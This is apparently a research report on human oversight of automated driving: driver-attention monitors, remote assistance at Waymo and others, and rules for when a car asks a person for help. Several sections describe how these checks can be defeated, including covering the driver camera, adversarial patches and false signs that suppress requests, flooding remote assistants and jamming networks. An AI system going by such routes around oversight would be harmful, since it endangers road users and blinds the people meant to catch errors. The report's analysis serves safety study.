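Tesla defended its approach in a statement to Consumer Reports, saying that Autopilot repeatedly reminds drivers to pay attention and that drivers who ignore the warnings lose the use of it. The recall added to these measures, but according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA tested updated cars with the camera obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began. A driver could therefore presumably undo much of the recall's benefit by covering the camera.

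Drivers also learn how the monitor works, and they can learn to nudge the wheel on time without watching the road. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received more than 3,800 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, and warnings escalated less often after the first week. The drivers may have become more attentive, but the researchers also saw them fit other activities between the warnings.

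Gaze tracking is a better measure, but a driver can look at a hazard without realising that the car won't respond to it. Trent Victor and colleagues showed this in a 2018 test-track study for Volvo, in which drivers supervised a highly reliable car. After about half an hour of uneventful driving, the car failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

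These drivers had expected the car to handle the object. A gaze camera would have rated them attentive and missed their mistake. The experiment is probably the best available guide to how drivers would respond to a visible attack on the car's perception, although it involved neither a VLM nor an attacker. A driver might look at a pedestrian, or at the sign telling the model to proceed, and keep waiting for the car to brake.

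### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, including EU countries. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a driver who is not, and make the warnings stronger if they have no effect. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. It must also be able to block further use of the system after prolonged inattention.

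The regulation allows a driver to look away for about five seconds before the first warning. In that time, a car at 100 km/h covers 139 metres. The dirty-road attacks on lane keeping pushed the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, so an attack could begin and succeed before the monitor warned the driver. The limit can prevent long periods of inattention, but it can't guarantee that the driver is looking during an attack.

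More European drivers may soon be supervising Tesla's system. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have provisionally approved it under the new name Tesla Assisted Driving, and a vote on wider EU approval could come in December 2026. The article also reports that the cars sometimes had trouble with speed limits and road signs in Belgian and Danish tests.

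US regulators have relied mainly on recalls rather than a detailed standard of this kind. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers prevent drivers from using Level 2 systems on unsuitable roads. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method for this and would act if it found a defect. Sumwalt called that position "misguided". The 2023 recall shows that this approach can force changes to millions of cars, but it came after years of crashes. Recalls prompted by crash data are even less suited to attacks, which may be too rare to show up as a trend.

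In September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

### Do supervised systems make driving safer?

Carmakers argue that a supervised system reduces crashes because the software doesn't get tired or distracted, and the driver can correct its errors. Tesla publishes lower crash rates for driving with Autopilot than without it. If Autopilot causes that difference, a somewhat less attentive driver could still be safer overall.

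The figures are hard to interpret. Tesla usually expresses them as miles driven per crash in which airbags or similar devices fired. NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to American police set off airbags, and that Tesla doesn't learn of every severe crash either. Leaving out minor crashes doesn't by itself bias the comparison, because both sides omit them. A larger problem is that people tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving.

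Both sides may be partly right, because the number of crashes depends on both how often the software makes a dangerous error and how often the driver misses it. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the driver misses 10% of them, causing ten crashes. If an update reduces the errors to ten over the same distance, but the driver relaxes and misses 40% of them, there are four crashes. The maker can correctly report that driving has become safer, even though a critic would be right that the driver is four times as likely to miss an error.

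Waymo sides with the critics on the related question of whether a company can reach driverless operation by gradually improving a Level 2 system. Its August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, calls that route a "false summit" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo argues that a fully autonomous system has to be purpose-built, and that simulated and supervised miles can't teach a company what it learns by driving without a human in the car.

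When a supervised car completes a journey safely, both the software and the driver may have contributed, so the record may not show what the software would have done alone. Drivers also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. A system can therefore be reliable enough that its driver stops paying close attention well before it is safe to use without supervision.

But Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants others to meet favor Waymo because of its head start. Tesla has begun to operate robotaxis, including the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is considering an investigation into reports that these robotaxis speed in school zones, so it is too early to treat them as proof that Waymo is wrong. Even if Waymo is right about how to build a driverless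 car, supervised systems might reduce crashes in the meantime.

### Why attacks are a harder test

Fewer ordinary errors can make up for a less attentive driver, but this doesn't hold for errors caused by attacks. Attackers choose how often to attack, and better software prevents the resulting errors only if it also resists the attack. If attacks cause ten dangerous errors, a driver who misses 10% will fail to stop one, and a driver who misses 40% will fail to stop four. An update that makes everyday driving safer could therefore leave the driver less prepared for an attack.

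Uneventful miles are also weak evidence about attacks. If failures occur at random at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so a driver with 12,000 trouble-free miles can be fairly confident only that dangerous failures happen less than about once every 4,000 miles. Even this assumes that the next mile is like the previous ones. An adversarial patch beside the road breaks that assumption, so the driver's past experience with the car is not evidence of how it will respond to the patch.

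Ordinary driving gives supervisors some practice. An owner may learn that the car brakes for shadows or changes lanes too late, and watch more carefully in those situations. But an attack may come on a road where the car has never made a mistake, and it may use an object that the driver has learned to ignore. Drivers pass stickers, graffiti and temporary notices every day, and almost none are malicious. Someone who took over at every odd-looking sign would constantly interrupt the car for no benefit, so drivers learn not to intervene.

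## What can remote operators catch, and what can they not?

In most driverless services, a remote assistant gets involved only when the car's software sends a request. Each request brings a new problem, so boredom matters less than it does for a supervising driver, who may have to watch for hours while nothing goes wrong. But the assistant has only a few seconds to understand a scene on a screen, and normally sees only the scenes the software has flagged.

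Much of what is public about remote operators' work comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Six said that nobody drives their vehicles remotely, while Tesla said that it allows remote driving as a last resort. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) adds that one of Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

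### How a car asks for help

A typical request has four steps:

1. The software meets a scene it can't resolve, or one where it could go on but would benefit from a second opinion. The car may stop or keep driving.
2. The car sends video and a question to a pool of assistants. Waymo's system chooses someone with certification for that type of question.
3. The assistant answers the question, approves a plan that the car has proposed, or suggests a different path.
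4. The software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

Motional, a robotaxi company, describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point. The car stops and proposes a plan. The remote assistant might instead suggest two lane changes to get round the blockage. The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026.

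Waymo said in its letter to Markey that advice arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the car has resolved the question by then. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. A team of senior staff in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing.

The software's final check works well for physical hazards. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The sensors could detect the cyclist whatever the remote assistant advised. The software is less able to check advice about what a sign or signal means, because its own interpretation may have been uncertain.

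Waymo doesn't intend its cars' requests for remote assistance to help avoid collisions. At 25 mph a car covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, so an answer that took that long would come too late. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

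### When a person drives from a distance

Tesla's remote operators work through a queue of requests. They can suggest a path, change the destination, or nudge a car a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, an operator can take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. But another passage in Tesla's letter allows direct control to begin only from a standstill.

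Waymo has a limited tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

A remote operator who can take over only when a car is nearly stationary can't stop one that is running a red light at 30 mph. The operator could, however, help a car that has stopped in a live lane because of a false sign.

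Network delay, or latency, matters more for remote driving than for advice because it affects both the video and every command. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and follow-up questions, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit and 8 metres at 60 mph.

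| Company | Where the staff work | One-way network delay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Multi-day course and simulation tests, then practice with live vehicles |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | About 60 days, including closed-course practice |
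| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Qualification programme of unstated length |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Classroom and driving instruction, then simulated cases |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Training to California's requirements, with regular tests |

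When a remote operator gives the vehicle advice, most of these delays are short compared with the time the operator needs to read the question and study the video. Waymo's delay is only a tenth of a second longer for operators abroad than for domestic ones, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises the company because this is a two-thirds increase.

Knowledge of local roads may matter more. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American staff.

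### Redundancy and its critics

The companies present remote help as an extra layer on a car that can already drive safely. Waymo calls it "a helpful safety redundancy." By the company's own figures, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Those cars had remote help available, so we can't tell from this result how much the software contributed and how much the remote assistants did.

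In 2025 Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance against an industry code of practice. The auditors visited a site and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the code and that the assistants were not driving the cars. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't measure how often assistants give wrong answers.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argues that the raw number isn't informative because its cars resolve most requests themselves. Markey's staff suspect that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. How a car handles a late or wrong answer from the operator matters more for safety, and the letters contain assurances about this but no data.

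Some experts worry about many cars needing help at once. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, has called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a requirement for enough staff to handle a large failure. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has argued that regulators should make companies prove their fleets could cope with an emergency such as an earthquake.

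### How many requests can 70 people answer?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. There were roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* reported that the fleet had passed 3,800 by September, but still gave the staffing figure as 70. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer one.

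Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Seventy people working without a pause could answer

70 × 60 / 30 = 140 requests a minute

With 3,000 vehicles, Waymo's assistants could answer one request per vehicle about every 21 minutes. With 3,800 vehicles and the same staff, the interval would be 27 minutes. The fleet drove about 400 miles a minute in February, so the assistants could have answered roughly one request for every three miles driven. The true rate is probably well below that, because the assistants don't work without pauses.

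This is plenty if requests arrive independently. If they averaged 100 a minute, most minutes would bring between about 80 and 120, and the staff would rarely fall far behind. The danger is a single event that makes many cars request help at the same time.

If each of the 3,000 vehicles asked for help once every five minutes, 600 requests would arrive each minute, and Waymo would need 300 assistants to keep up. With only 70, a queue would form. If each car had to wait for an answer, the queue would eventually stop growing because waiting cars don't send new requests. At that point, each car would drive for five minutes and then wait about 16 minutes, and about 2,200 of the 3,000 cars would be in the queue at any moment.

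Shorter requests would help, but even at 10 seconds each, the staff could answer only 420 a minute. The shortage could be worse because some assistants aren't certified to take every type of request. The calculation assumes that cars can't continue without an answer, but Waymo says they usually can. Events in San Francisco tested that claim in December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit almost a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

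Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may ask an assistant to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. The outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers, which in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

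The total number of requests probably wasn't the problem. Even if every one of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 assistants could have answered them all in about 50 minutes. The requests must therefore have been bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or gone to a smaller group of qualified staff. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to determine which.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. A remote assistant who answers one car's question at a time may not know which cars those are.

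Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

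American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Investigation*, which opened an inquiry in October 2025, describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that drove around a school bus, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software because cars had sometimes stopped for a bus and then set off again before its signals ended (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). All the affected vehicles already had the update when Waymo filed the report.

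The clearest evidence of a remote assistant's mistake comes from Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on the morning of 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

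Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car set off, so the remote assistant may have seen other traffic moving past. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

Markey's staff ask whether a slow connection or an assistant without an American licence might have been the cause. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The assistant may simply have misjudged what was on the screen.

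The incident also tests the claim that a car will reject unsafe advice. Waymo's software sent the query because it was uncertain whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road ahead was presumably clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The car would likewise have little basis for rejecting a false sign when the road ahead is clear.

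One wrong answer from a remote assistant doesn't show how often assistants make mistakes, or that they caused the other school-bus incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that another Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March. In most of these cases, it isn't clear from public accounts whether an assistant was involved.

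The recall didn't end the problem, as Koopman argued early in 2026 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

### What changes under attack

In these incidents the cars at least had a reason to ask for help, but a silent failure produces no request. If the software has misread a scene, the chance that the mistake gets past remote assistance is

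P(no request) + P(request) × P(wrong answer)

Suppose the software asks for help with 80% of its ordinary mistakes, and remote assistants answer 2% of those requests wrongly. About 22% of the mistakes get through. If an attack cuts the share of mistakes that prompt a request to 5%, about 95% get through. Even perfect assistants would make almost no difference in that case, so the method of triggering requests matters more than the assistants' skill.

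Some companies monitor their fleets, but that doesn't mean someone watches each car drive. Zoox says its staff monitor its robotaxis but are not "in the loop" until the software sends a request. Waymo says nobody passively monitors its cars to decide when to intervene.

When a request arrives, what the assistant can notice depends on the type of attack. An adversarial patch on a stop sign is unlikely to fool an assistant who has clear video. A realistic false closure sign could fool both the software and the assistant. Someone at the roadside might see that the sign is taped to a lamp post, but the assistant sees only what the cameras captured.

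The wording of a request can also distract the assistant from the problem. A car that treats a false closure sign as real may request a route around the closure, and an assistant in a hurry might draw one without questioning the sign. Waymo measures its assistants on both speed and accuracy. It also suspends their certification as soon as they make a mistake, which gives them a strong reason to be careful.

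Attackers could also target the connection. If a Waymo car loses contact with remote assistance, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's and Nuro's vehicles also move to a safe state without help. Cars that can stop safely on their own don't depend on people to avoid a crash, although Markey's staff treat this behavior as evidence that the cars depend on people. The larger risk is that jamming the mobile network in a busy district would make many cars stop at once, as they did in the blackout. A car whose software has misread the scene may also choose a bad place to stop.

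An attacker might be able to overload remote assistants without hacking anything. If ordinary requests took up 100 of the 140 that Waymo's assistants could answer each minute, an attacker would need to cause just over 40 more. A confusing object at a junction that two robotaxis pass each minute might produce two requests a minute, so about 20 such objects would fill the remaining capacity. Genuine requests would then wait behind the false ones. There appears to be no public record of such an attack on a robotaxi fleet, and assistants who saw the same object repeatedly would probably become suspicious.

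Companies can limit the damage from a flood of requests. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet protects people on the road, but it could also let an attacker shut down part of the service.

Remote assistants are most useful against attacks that leave a car stuck or slow to proceed. If a false sign makes a car wait at an empty junction, an assistant has time to study the video and get the car moving again.

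### Rules in California, Germany and the UK

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Markey has announced a bill that would set rules for where remote assistants work, their qualifications and the network delay, and would require companies to report more. Better reporting could show how often assistants give wrong answers, but limits on delay would not help when a car fails to request assistance.

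California's permits for driverless vehicles require companies testing the vehicles to have a communication link to a remote operator and to train the operators, a requirement Zoox cites in its letter. Since July 2026, companies have also had to let emergency workers speak to a remote operator through the vehicle, and officials have been able to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict a service quickly. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported such an order on 17 November, after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101.

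Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021, who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and can deactivate it. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must put itself in a safe state if the connection fails. The supervisor has to respond to the vehicle's signals but doesn't have to watch it continuously, so the law doesn't ensure that anyone notices an attack that produces no signal. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, for a five-year trial.

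In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to oversee journeys with no responsible person in the vehicle. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services before that. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad.

The British Act makes the operator responsible for detecting problems during a journey as well as responding to them. That duty comes closer to covering silent failures than a duty to answer requests does. However, an operator could meet it with more software rather than more people, and that software would need an independent channel to notice an attack.

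## How should a car decide when to call for a person?

Remote assistance normally begins with a request from the car, so the software has to determine when its plan is doubtful enough to interrupt someone. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's definition, which covers help for a system that "encounters a situation it cannot manage" but doesn't specify how the system would detect one. Requesting help too often will hold up traffic and overload the people who answer, but if requests are too rare, the car will carry out plans a person would have rejected.

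### The cost of each choice

At any moment the car can continue with its plan, slow down, ask a person or stop. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost, meaning the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. To compare continuing with asking, let

- p be the probability that the plan is dangerously wrong
- H be the harm if the car carries out a wrong plan
- a be the fixed cost of asking, which is mostly the person's time
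- τ be the delay in seconds between the question and the car acting on the answer
- w be the cost of each second of delay
- m be the probability that a wrong plan goes ahead anyway, because the answer is wrong or late.

Continuing has an expected cost of pH, and asking has an expected cost of a + wτ + pmH. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p > (a + wτ) / ((1 − m)H)

A longer delay raises this threshold by increasing both wτ and m. If the car keeps moving and the answer always takes longer than the time to hazard, m is 1 and asking is never worthwhile, no matter how doubtful the plan is.

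Suppose H is 10,000 units. Slowing adds a penalty of 5 units and halves the expected harm. Asking adds a penalty of 20, including the delay, and fails to correct one wrong plan in five. Stopping adds a penalty of 100 and removes the danger.

| Choice | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000p | Below 0.1% |
| Slow down | 5 + 5,000p | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Ask | 20 + 2,000p | 0.5% to 4% |
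| Stop | 100 | Above 4% |

If slowing down weren't an option, the formula would put the threshold for asking at 0.25%.

Stopping is often worse than in this example. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that in many incidents with failing automated vehicles, first responders had to get remote help or disable the self-driving system themselves. A car stopped on a fast road also endangers the traffic behind it.

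The right answer can change while the car waits for it. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that asks whether a gap is big enough for a left turn. "Go" may be correct when the car asks but wrong by the time the reply arrives. The system sends a question when the planner is uncertain or the risk of a collision is rising, and shows the remote operator how that risk will change with the delay. The car then rejects answers that are out of date or physically impossible. In closed-loop tests in CARLA with a simulated human delay, the system had up to 8.98 times fewer collisions than one that ignored the delay. This is good evidence for including τ in the rule. However, the risk display depends on the objects the car has detected, so an attack that hides an object would distort the display too.

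The bigger difficulty is that the car doesn't know p. It has only an estimate, and a successful attack can push that estimate close to zero when the plan is almost certainly wrong. The car would then continue even if its designers had chosen every cost correctly. Developers have several ways to estimate p or to detect that something is wrong:

| Trigger | Input | Output | Guarantee | What breaks it |
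|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probabilities behind one answer, or the model's own statement | A number from 0 to 1 | None | An attack that makes the wrong answer more probable |
| Calibrated confidence | The same, plus past answers marked right or wrong | A corrected number | None, though developers can check it on past data | New conditions, or scores that don't separate right from wrong |
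| Conformal prediction | Scores for several actions, plus calibration examples | A set of plausible actions | The set contains the right action at a chosen average rate | Scenes unlike the calibration examples |
| Repeated runs or several models | Several answers about one scene | The share that agree | None | An attack that changes every answer in the same way |
| Sensor conflict | Camera, lidar, radar and map data | The size of the mismatch | None in general | A false meaning with correct geometry, or an old map |
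| Attack detector | The camera image | Clean or attacked | None beyond its measured accuracy | A kind of attack absent from its tests |

### Confidence and calibration

A VLM assigns a probability to each token it could output next, so software can compare the probability of "go" with that of "stop". *VLAConf* (2026), a paper about VLAs for robots, describes a method called INSIGHT that uses such probabilities to predict when a robot should request assistance. The paper also points out that many VLAs generate a continuous path and have no such probabilities. Driving models that output a trajectory would presumably have the same problem.

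A model can also decline to answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tested whether VLMs do this when they should. It paired each question with two sets of real camera images, one with enough evidence to answer it and one without. For a question about whether a car is moving, for example, the second set might lack the earlier frames. Five untuned models still answered 30% to 71% of the questions that lacked enough evidence, and they declined to answer 7% to 17% of the questions that had enough.

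Fine-tuning two of the models on similar pairs cut the unsupported answers to between 0.4% and 1.8%. This is a large improvement, although the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Such fine-tuning would help with an ordinary blind spot, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. But an attack adds false evidence, so a model trained to detect missing evidence may still answer.

A model's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers often calibrate a model with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind its probabilities by a number T that they choose using past answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a study outside driving, used a T of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which left an average gap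 of about 5 percentage points between the model's calibrated confidence and its accuracy. When GPT-4o was free to decline, it was more likely to decline than to answer if its confidence was below 77%.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence a good trigger. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which answers a person should check. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives an AUROC of 50%, and GPT-4o achieved 90% in the study above.

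Driving models did much worse. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs on questions from French driving theory tests, using a separate uncertainty score to calculate the AUROC. On clean images, all five had AUROCs between 49% and 57%. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest, at 56.6%, but its calibration error was 24 percentage points. DriveFusionQA, which was fine-tuned for driving questions, had the smallest calibration error, 13.5 points, and the lowest AUROC.

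They also added glare, fog, blur and lens smears to the images. On a second set of questions about street scenes, glare cut Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% without glare and 93% with it, so its confidence did not fall as it made more errors.

An attacker can make this worse with white-box attacks, which raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Temperature scaling gives little protection. Suppose "go" has a raw score 6 points higher than "stop". The model's confidence in "go" is 99.8% before scaling and 81% after dividing the scores by 4.1. An attacker who widens the gap to 12 points raises the scaled confidence to 95%.

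Some attacks may leave the model with lower confidence in its answer. The search that produced the CHAI signs scored them only on the model's final answer, so a sign that barely tipped the model towards "go" counted as a success. A confidence threshold might catch that sign, at least until the attacker started searching for signs that also produced high confidence.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

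Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to apply it to planning with a language model, as far as they knew. Their method, KnowNo, was for robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls and one is metal. It works as follows:

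1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each action y in scene x a probability f(x, y).
3. Beforehand, the researchers collected N scenes with known right actions. For each one they calculated κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ), which is large when the model gave the right action a low probability.
4. They chose an acceptable error rate ε and sorted the values of κ. The threshold q is the kth smallest, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
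5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action with f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 calibration scenes and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 30%. A car using the same rule might assign "wait" a probability of 55%, "go round" 35% and "reverse" 10%. The first two meet the 30% cutoff, so the car would call for a person.

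The guarantee is that the right action is in the set at least 1 − ε of the time:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

where C(x) is the set the robot keeps and y is now the right action. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because poor probabilities produce larger sets and more questions. When a robot arm had to sort toy food according to preferences it only partly knew, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler rule with no guarantee, set to achieve the same planning success, asked at 72% of steps.

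If a new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its κ is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scenes' values, so it exceeds the threshold no more than ε of the time. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. An attacker violates it by choosing a scene because the model gives the right action a low probability there. If a false sign gives "go" a probability of 97%, only "go" remains in the set and the car doesn't call for a person.

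Adding attacked scenes to the calibration data would help only if future attacks resembled them. Even then, the guarantee is an average over all scenes, so if one scene in 100,000 is an attack, a method could fail on every attack and still meet a 99% target. KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot has an accurate description of the objects around it. A perception attack can make that description wrong. The later method *LBAP* (2024) also checks whether each action is feasible, which could expose a bad plan if the check used information the attacker hadn't altered.

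*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) adapted the idea to driving. One language model proposes several paths from a text description of the scene, and a second scores them. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely ones. If the remaining paths are similar enough, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk. If they differ too much, or none remains, a person takes control. With a 10% error rate, raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the share of decisions handed to a person from 0% to 35%. KnowNo handed over every decision on the same task because it could not treat similar paths as equivalent.

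However, SafePath's main safety result, an average collision rate of 0.13% (about half that of the VLM-based planner DriveVLM), doesn't test human help because it came from a setting in which the system never called anyone. The paper also extends its guarantee from a set of paths to the single path the car chooses, which is valid only if similar paths are equally safe. Under attack, the car might propose several similar paths past the same unseen pedestrian and fail to call for help because the paths are similar.

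In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) address the problem of averaging by setting a separate threshold for dangerous scenes, so that many safe scenes can't hide poor performance on the dangerous ones. Their monitor gives a VLM a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and raises an alarm unless it can rule out a collision. They tested it in CARLA on 15,321 frames involving hard braking, pedestrians and walls, aiming to catch 90% of the frames in which following the path would cause a collision.

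| | Qwen3-VL | Cosmos-Reason2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous frames caught by the VLM alone | 4.6% | 39.1% |
| Dangerous frames caught by the calibrated monitor | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Safe frames that set off the monitor | 51.8% | 44.5% |

The monitor found most of the danger that the VLMs alone had missed, but it also raised an alarm in about half of the safe frames. About 16% of the test frames were dangerous, and only about one alarm in four was correct. In ordinary driving, where danger is much rarer, almost every alarm would be false. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their results, because neighbouring video frames resemble each other and the test scenarios differed from the calibration ones. They didn't test attacks.

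### Disagreement between runs, models and sensors

A VLM's output varies between runs, so software can run the same query several times and count how often each answer appears. *LUNA-AD* (2026) describes a driving system in which several copies of a model each propose an action and another agent rates how likely each proposal is to be correct. *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts similar votes into probabilities and trains a smaller model to reproduce them, so the car doesn't have to run the large model repeatedly. The complete system drove better in closed-loop tests than versions without the voting or the confidence ratings.

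Voting across repeated runs exposes weak attacks better than strong ones. Suppose the model must choose between "go" and "stop", and the runs are independent. If an attack makes each run wrong 60% of the time, five runs will disagree about 91% of the time, so the car can call for help. If the attack makes each run wrong 95% of the time, all five will be wrong 77% of the time. Using different models would help if they had different weaknesses, but combining several VLMs gave little protection against the roadside patches.

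Different sensors are a better source of disagreement. If the camera software and the radar each estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car can calculate

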